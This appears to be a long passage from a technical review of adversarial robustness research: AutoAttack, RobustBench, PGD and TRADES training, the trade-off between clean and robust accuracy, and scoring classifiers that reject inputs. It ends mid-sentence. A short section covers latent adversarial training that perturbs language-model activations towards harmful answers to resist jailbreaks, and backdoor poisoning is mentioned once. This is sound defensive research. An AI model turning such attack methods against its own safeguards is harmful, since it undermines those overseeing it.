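The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss tends to level off after a few iterations. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss.

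That loss can also fail, because its gradient can vanish when the differences between scores are large. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 2. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is proportional to this probability. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same but lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

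AutoAttack's second component therefore runs Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a score before softmax):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant with a slightly different denominator and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

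The third component, FAB, is also targeted, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as lost if any attack succeeds.

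Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that needs far more computation. Combining four attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. The attack with the new loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while Square Attack was up to 70 points behind.

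These results explain why AutoAttack replaced PGD alone as the usual test. It is still popular in 2026, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes this to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It gave one model a robustness score of 18.50%, which Croce and colleagues lowered to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish.

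Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. They assembled sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under l-infinity budgets and on at least 12 under l2 budgets. AutoAttack is best understood as Croce and Hein described it, as a minimum test that a defence has to pass.

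### Three points in three years

Mądry and colleagues had invited attacks on their own work. In a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they released their code but at first kept the parameters of the network secret. They published the parameters in December 2017, and from then on anyone could mount a white-box attack. (The 45.8% in the original paper belongs to a separately trained network.)

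| Attack on the released network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| 20-step PGD | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| 20-step PGD with 10 random starts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

The total drop from 47.04% to 44.04% amounts to 300 of the 10,000 test images. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, seven had higher published scores than this network but lower scores under AutoAttack, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

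The measured robustness of PGD training has barely changed under years of attack, which makes it a good baseline, and designers of new defences still compare their methods with it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), for instance, compares its method with 3-step and 40-step PGD training. The three perform similarly up to a perturbation budget of 0.020, but not beyond it.

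### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, made this kind of re-testing routine. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. To be listed, designers must publish a paper and provide the trained model, which the maintainers then test with AutoAttack. The maintainers also invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, and show the lowest score anyone has obtained next to AutoAttack's. By 2021 the site had more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download, so that people could test new attacks on more than the same one or two networks.

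The entry rules exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each image. Much the same features had misled testers in 2018. Croce and colleagues exclude these models because no standard attack works reliably on them, and accept that this biases the ranking. The ranking also has no column for rejected inputs, so defences with a reject option need a different kind of test.

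Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries were "still variants of PGD adversarial training", with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. The same is true of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD training ranks last, with 18.95% robust accuracy. The top entry, with 42.66%, also uses adversarial training, but with a much larger network and 50 million synthetic images.

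The runner-up shows why the invitation to outsiders is useful. It adds a filter called MeanSparse to the leading model after training, which raised the score under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. Another attack replaced the filter with a smoother function when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018. This reduced the score to 42.25%, slightly below that of the leading model without the filter.

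### Outside the training conditions

PGD training provides no proof that a network will resist attacks it has not been tested against. Some other methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. But Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with what adversarial training achieves in practice for CIFAR-10 and large budgets.

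Robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same 18-layer network with PGD at several budgets, then attacked each version at every budget with 20-step PGD. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
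|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The accuracy of the network trained at 4/255 drops from 65.51% to 36.57% when the attacker's budget doubles to 8/255. Most of this drop comes from the stronger attack, since even the network trained at 8/255 reaches only 43.10% against it. The remaining 6.5 points come from training at too small a budget, and this loss grows to 14.4 points for the network trained at 2/255. However, training at a large budget lowers accuracy on clean and weakly attacked images.

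Hou and Liu's remedy is a single network that takes the budget as an additional input. It does well on CIFAR-10, with 45.16% accuracy at 8/255, but on Tiny ImageNet their wider version reaches only 21.82% at that budget, compared with 39.61% for ordinary PGD training. Whoever runs such a network must also choose which budget to enter without knowing the attacker's.

No training can help once an attacker may change every pixel by more than half its range, because, as Mądry and colleagues note, the attacker can then turn any image uniformly grey. Attackers who cannot see the model's parameters seem to gain less from larger changes. In *RobustBlack* (2024), only one such attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against adversarially trained models, even when extremely large changes were allowed. By Athalye and colleagues' reasoning, this is stronger evidence that the attacks are weak than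 that the models are robust.

Changing the norm can have a similar effect. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model that resists small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which RobustBench does not test. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network seemed to resist l2 attacks far better than one would expect from l-infinity training, even when the perturbations were large enough to confuse a person. Under l-infinity attacks, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, later lowered the released network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the gradient-based Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Some gradient masking is therefore likely even in this network, and the l2 result, which was measured with PGD, may be too favourable.

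The ranking of defences is equally sensitive to the choice of budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison moved at least two places.

Some changes to an image do not fit any of these norms well. For example, an attacker can stretch parts of a picture, which alters many pixel values greatly but leaves the object recognisable. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tried a range of attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that l-infinity training did not protect well against the others. Training with an l2 budget gave more protection, and training with both norms added little. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) assumes that defenders will not foresee every attack, and has them update the model when a new one appears. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained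 models, especially those trained with l2 budgets, also tend to be more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions that no attacker designed.

All of these attacks happen after training. An attacker may instead tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that later triggers a wrong label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adversarial training can make a classifier more stable around each image without revealing the backdoor.

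### Beyond small images

Researchers now also apply PGD training to large language models. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, which an attacker cannot shift slightly like pixel values, so latent adversarial training perturbs the network's internal activations instead. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps to push the activations towards a harmful answer, within an l2 budget of 6, and trains the model to give a harmless answer anyway. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes eight steps at four depths of the network, with a budget of 2, to train models of 7 to 9 billion parameters not to leak private information. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbations push a model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training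 teaches it to disagree. The argument for perturbing activations is that they represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so the effects of training may last better. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which uses a budget of 0.05, reduces the computation needed by freezing the original model and training only a small added component. Budgets for different models and layers are not directly comparable, and they are harder to justify than 8/255 is for a photograph, because nobody can look at a perturbed activation and judge whether its meaning has stayed the same.

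## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and how far can the loss be reduced?

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench includes three similar networks that show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. All three are wide residual networks (WRNs), which are named for their depth and width. A WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

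| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |

In the table, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points, or about one more mistake for every 13 photographs. TRADES, the modified training objective, lowers it by almost 10. But different groups trained these networks over several years, so the rows differ in more than the objective. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained the same WRN-34-10 with both methods under identical conditions, three times each. PGD training reached 85.11% clean accuracy and 51.63% under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 84.53% and 52.92%. The nine-point robustness lead of TRADES in the table therefore seems to come mostly from other training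 choices, such as when to stop training.

Papers on robust models usually compare them with each other and not with ordinary networks, which hides the loss in accuracy. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for all 186 models on four of RobustBench's lists. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 average 87.5% clean accuracy, which is 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or the closest available design. Where the design matches exactly, the average loss is 7.9 points. It is 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, 8.5 for ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. The best robust models beat their matched ordinary network by 0.4 points at most. These figures are rough because the ordinary networks' scores come from published papers and software libraries, not from networks trained for the comparison.

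### A case where the loss is unavoidable

One explanation is that some of the patterns that help a classifier on ordinary images are patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial classification problem in which this happens and proved that no classifier can escape it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

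x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} drawn independently from N(ηy, 1)

Here N(ηy, 1) is a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03, and there are 10,000 weak features. The reliable feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

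Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem, not only the simple average. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an l-infinity attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

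(p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%.

The bound holds because attacked inputs of one class look exactly like clean inputs of the other. In 95% of attacked inputs, the reliable feature is right and the weak features point to the wrong class. These look the same as the 5% of clean inputs from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier has to label both groups the same way, so it is right about the attacked group only as often as it is wrong about the clean group. With a clean error of 1%, it can be wrong about at most a fifth of the clean group, so it is right about at most a fifth of the attacked group, which is 19% of all attacked inputs. It could instead use its permitted errors to get some of the other attacked inputs right, but it would gain much less because these resemble the most common kind of clean input.

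Between 95% and 99% clean accuracy, each additional point of clean accuracy lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier achieves by using only the reliable feature. More training data would not raise the limit, because it holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

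Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training does not find a robust classifier in this problem, even though one exists. For a standard type of linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of p on both.

### Do photographs behave like this?

The theorem applies to an invented distribution, which photographs may not resemble. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while after adversarial training it ignored them. They then used ordinary training on selected pixels. A classifier trained on only the well-correlated pixels was robust, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy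 but lowered robustness.

The evidence for deep networks is less direct. In a network trained with PGD, the input gradient is largest at edges and other features that people can see, whereas in an ordinary network it looks like noise. When an attack on the PGD-trained network makes much larger changes than those used in training, the altered images often look to a person like the wrong class. Attacks of that size on an ordinary network produce a noisy version of the original. These results suggest that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, but they don't show how much the discarded features contributed to accuracy.

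The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but that this advantage disappeared and then reversed as the training set grew. Goodfellow and others had expected an improvement because they thought of adversarial examples as a particularly useful kind of additional training data. The reversal fits Tsipras and colleagues' explanation, since a network needs many examples to learn which weak features are reliable. Adding clean images to each training batch did not remove the loss of accuracy.

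Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still depend on brittle features for their accuracy, and would lose some of it when trained not to use them. People classify photographs accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, which might suggest that accuracy and robustness are compatible. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, potentially because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

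### The argument from separation

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy on real images, because images of different classes lie far enough apart. Suppose any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart in l-infinity distance, and a classifier gives every point the label of the nearest image. An attacker who moves an image by at most ε leaves it within ε of the original, and therefore more than ε from every image of another class. The nearest image still has the right label, so the classifier is correct on all the original images and on every point within ε of them.

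For a budget of 8/255, the images must be more than 16/255 apart. This is a weak requirement, because two photographs meet it if just one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 16 steps. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard image datasets are separated by more than this, and concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods and not from the data. (If two images of different classes were closer than 2ε, the point halfway between them would be a robust error for one of them, unless the model could express low confidence there instead of choosing.)

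The argument shows that some function is accurate and robust on the images in the dataset, but not that anyone could learn it from the training images alone. The nearest-image classifier is perfect only if its stored examples include the test images and their labels.

Separation within a dataset is also weaker evidence than it appears, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from opposite classes nearly always differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, over 40 times the required distance of 0.12. Yet the theorem still rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Separation shows that a classifier can be accurate and robust on the images in the dataset, but doesn't establish this for new images.

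### The argument from too little data

Other researchers accept that a classifier both accurate and robust may exist, and attribute the lost accuracy to the difficulty of learning it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for simple data distributions that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. A training set large enough for ordinary training may therefore be too small for adversarial training.

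In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs. They constructed a problem in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, so unlimited data would remove any conflict between the two. With limited data, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy. Poor optimisation could not be the cause, because the problem was convex, meaning that training reliably finds the best solution for its data. Adding unlabelled examples recovered most of the lost accuracy.

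These results are compatible because each proof is about a different distribution. Together they show that clean accuracy can fall because of the data distribution itself or because there are too few examples. For real images, adding training data should soon stop helping if the distribution is the main cause, but should raise clean and robust accuracy together if the main cause is a shortage of data. Experiments on CIFAR-10 since 2019 mostly support the shortage explanation.

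### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Whatever its cause, the trade-off is something a designer may want to control. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. Such an input is either misclassified before anyone attacks it, or it is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push it across. No input can be in both groups, so the shares add up:

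R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

R_nat is the natural error, which is 100% minus the clean accuracy, and R_bdy is the boundary error. The first table gives estimates of both. The ordinary network has a natural error of 5.2%. Its boundary error is 94.8%, because AutoAttack fools it on every image it would otherwise get right. Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, and the TRADES network has 15.1% and 31.8%.

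Minimising natural error can greatly increase robust error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an interval from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε that alternate between the negative and the positive class. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" ignores its input, so it is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and its robust error is only 50%.

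Neither error is suitable for gradient-based training, because each input counts as either right or wrong and a small change in the parameters usually changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smooth upper bounds. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign gives the label, an input counts towards the boundary error only if some allowed x′ gives f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. A decreasing function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero satisfies

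R_bdy ≤ E[ max_{x′} φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

for any positive λ. Whenever an attack can flip the sign, the right-hand side counts at least 1, and otherwise it counts something that is not negative. Lowering this bound pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

For several classes, they used the cross-entropy loss for both parts, which gives the TRADES objective:

min_θ E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} L(p(x), p(x′)) ]

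Here p(x) is the model's class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, weighted by β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ), is large if an attacker can change the model's output by perturbing the clean image. PGD training instead uses a single term that compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label.

The program finds x′ with ten PGD steps, starting from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical at the start and the gradient would be zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. The second term does not involve the correct label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images.

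A method based on TRADES won a NeurIPS 2018 contest that drew about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.4% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

### Choosing the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Five of the results are below.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
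| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by less than one. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

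The best weight depends on the network and the data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES to train a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Their training data included 50 million computer-generated images. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without improving robustness, as accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

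### What has improved both accuracies

TRADES lets a designer choose a point on the curve between clean and robust accuracy, while other changes have moved the curve. The table below compares pairs of CIFAR-10 models that differ mainly in one respect. The figures for weight perturbation come from Sournac and colleagues. The others come from RobustBench, using the lowest robust accuracy reported for each model.

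| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs (WRN-70-16) | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Better generated images (WRN-70-16) | 88.74% → 93.25% | 66.10% → 70.69% |
| Larger network (18 layers → WRN-70-16) | 87.35% → 88.74% | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| Weight perturbation, added to TRADES (WRN-34-10) | 84.53% → 84.89% | 52.92% → 55.85% |
| Newer loss (WRN-28-10) | 92.44% → 92.16% | 67.31% → 67.73% |
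| Mixing with an ordinary network | 93.25% → 95.19% | 70.69% → 69.71% |

Adding training images helps the most, and it raises both accuracies. The extra images can be photographs from outside CIFAR-10 or generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used only 50 million, but from a better diffusion model, a type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. This added about 4.5 points to both accuracies, so image quality seems to matter more than quantity. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data.

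Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated images more systematically by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and testing each version with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

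Clean accuracy rises by 17 points and robust accuracy by almost as much. They could not rise together like this if the trade-off at this level came from the nature of photographs. But the experiment probably exaggerates the value of generated images. Vision transformers need a lot of data, so this one does unusually badly without the generated images. Wu and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, and repeating the same 50,000 photographs that many times makes robust overfitting more likely. The results between 20% and 90% generated images are more informative, and both accuracies still rise over that range. The model does about as well when trained only on generated images.

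A larger network mainly improves robust accuracy. With the same 100 million generated images, an 18-layer network reached 58.50% robust accuracy, a WRN-28-10 63.38% and a WRN-70-16 66.10%, while clean accuracy rose by less than 1.5 points across these networks. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' early finding that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training.

Weight perturbation trains the model against worst-case changes to its parameters as well as to the image. Before each update, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies the update to the original parameters. This favours solutions where the parameters can change slightly without raising the loss much, and these tend to do better on new images. Sournac and colleagues found that it added almost 3 points of robust accuracy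 to TRADES and 2 to PGD training, without lowering clean accuracy. However, when they also blanked out random patches of the training images, adding weight perturbation to PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

Newer losses have mixed results. The one in the table changes how the second term of TRADES measures the distance between outputs. On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, it gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.3 of clean accuracy, differences too small to matter much. Without extra images, Sournac and colleagues measured 85.04% clean accuracy and 56.18% under AutoAttack for this loss, barely ahead of TRADES with weight perturbation. Their own method, EV-AT, which they designed mainly to make confidence more informative under attack, reached 88.16% and 55.38%. Compared with TRADES plus weight perturbation, its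 robust accuracy was half a point lower and its clean accuracy more than 3 points higher. EV-AT also uses weight perturbation, and removing it lowered the combined score on clean and attacked images by 3 points.

### Mixing two networks

The last row of the table takes a different approach and combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. In the simplest version, the system averages their class probabilities:

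m_i = (1 − α) · g_i + α · h_i

Here g comes from the ordinary network and h from the robust one. If an attacker makes the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1, the mixture still scores the correct class higher as long as the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the required lead is about 0.67. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05, the lead is 0.85 and the attack fails.

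When the robust network has low confidence, the ordinary network's output determines the mixture's prediction. For example, if the robust network gives a clean photograph of a cat 0.40 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", it would be wrong on its own. If the ordinary network gives "cat" 0.99, a mixture with weight 0.4 on the ordinary network and 0.6 on the robust one gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and "dog" less than 0.28. This works well only if the robust network usually has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

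Two such systems are on RobustBench. MixedNUTS, which transforms the networks' outputs before averaging them and needs no further training, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. The other system uses a third network to set the mixture for each image and reaches 95.23% and 68.06%. A robust network of the same design, trained with the same amount of generated data, reaches 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. Compared with that network, MixedNUTS gains almost 2 points of clean accuracy and loses about 1 point of robust accuracy, which is a better trade-off than lowering the weight in TRADES usually gives. The drawback is that both networks must process every image.

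### The best results so far

The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is a WRN-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million generated images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first as of June 2026. *VanillaBench* instead lists a version with the MeanSparse filter, which reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. As on CIFAR-100, however, a further attack reduced the filtered model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unfiltered model's.

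RobustBench's list may no longer show the best available models. *VanillaBench* found in July 2026 that the newest model on the list dated from 2024. The list does not include the largest vision transformer that Wu and colleagues presented in 2025. After 10,000 epochs of TRADES with generated images, that model reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than RobustBench's top entry. On CIFAR-100, it reached 82.45% and 44.07%. Outsiders have had less opportunity to attack it than the listed models, but it is a standard design with no filter or random component that would be likely to mask gradients.

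The top model on RobustBench has less than half the natural error of Mądry and colleagues' network (6.3%, down from 12.9%) and less than half the boundary error (20.0%, down from 43.1%). Most of the accuracy that adversarial training lost in 2017 was therefore avoidable. Wu and colleagues' model is even more accurate on clean images than the ordinary WRN-28-10 in the first table. That comparison is uneven, though, because an ordinary transformer might also benefit from the generated images, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Nearly 4 points of clean accuracy are still missing, and Tsipras and colleagues' explanation may still explain those.

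Robust accuracy still needs to improve a lot, and larger networks and datasets may not be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their measurements of how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and that it would be impractical to get far beyond the present record by scaling alone.

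They also showed people a small set of attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. A budget of 8/255 is apparently enough to change what a few 32-by-32-pixel images show, which makes their original labels wrong.

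## How should a classifier that may reject inputs be scored and attacked?

A classifier with a reject option can classify an image correctly, classify it incorrectly or reject it. Robust accuracy does not specify how to count rejections, and researchers have counted them in several ways that can make the same model look much better or worse.

### Counting the rejections

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 test images, and a classifier labels 530 of them correctly and 470 wrongly. A common rule sets the confidence threshold so that the model accepts 95% of its correct predictions. Say this threshold rejects 27 correct predictions and 95 wrong ones. The model then accepts 878 images, 503 with the right label and 375 with a wrong one.

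| Measure | No rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 87.8% |
| Accepted accuracy | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Right labels, as a share of all images | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all images | 47.0% | 37.5% |

Accepted accuracy, the accuracy on images the model did not reject, rises by 4.3 points. But the model still accepts 375 errors, or four out of every five, and gives fewer right answers than before. The example is close to a real result from *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), in which Pang, Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained 18-layer network with ten-step PGD. Rejection by confidence raised the network's accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23%.

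The choice of images used to set the threshold also matters. The example sets it using the correct predictions on attacked images, but someone running a classifier does not know which images an attacker has changed. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) fixes the threshold in advance so that the model keeps 99% of its correct predictions on clean images. The same threshold then applies under every attack. It may reject far more than 1% of the correct predictions on attacked images, because perturbations usually lower confidence.

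### Measures that cover every threshold

A single threshold may suit one method better than another, so many comparisons use a measure that covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong predictions accepted as the threshold varies. In the example, one point on the curve is where the model accepts 95% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

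This area measures only the ranking, so a poor classifier can have a high value. Pang and colleagues tested CARL and ATRO, two methods that train a rejector together with the classifier, against 100-step PGD. ATRO had the larger area, 0.654 compared with CARL's 0.539, but its accuracy on accepted inputs was lower, at 36.04% compared with 51.67%.

A risk-coverage curve takes the classifier's errors into account as well. It shows how the risk changes as the model accepts more inputs, and there are two ways to define that risk:

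selective risk = accepted errors / accepted inputs

generalized risk = accepted errors / all inputs

In the example, the selective risk is 375/878, or 42.7%, and the generalized risk is 37.5%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a popular summary, the area under the usual curve, gives too much weight to a few confident errors. At low coverage, the model accepts only its most confident predictions, so one error is a large share of those accepted. With 10,000 test images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, this weighting favoured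 a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking than its rival, because the rival had made a few very confident errors on images whose labels were ambiguous or wrong.

Traub and colleagues therefore plot generalized risk instead and call the area under that curve AUGRC. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. If a is the accuracy without rejection, then

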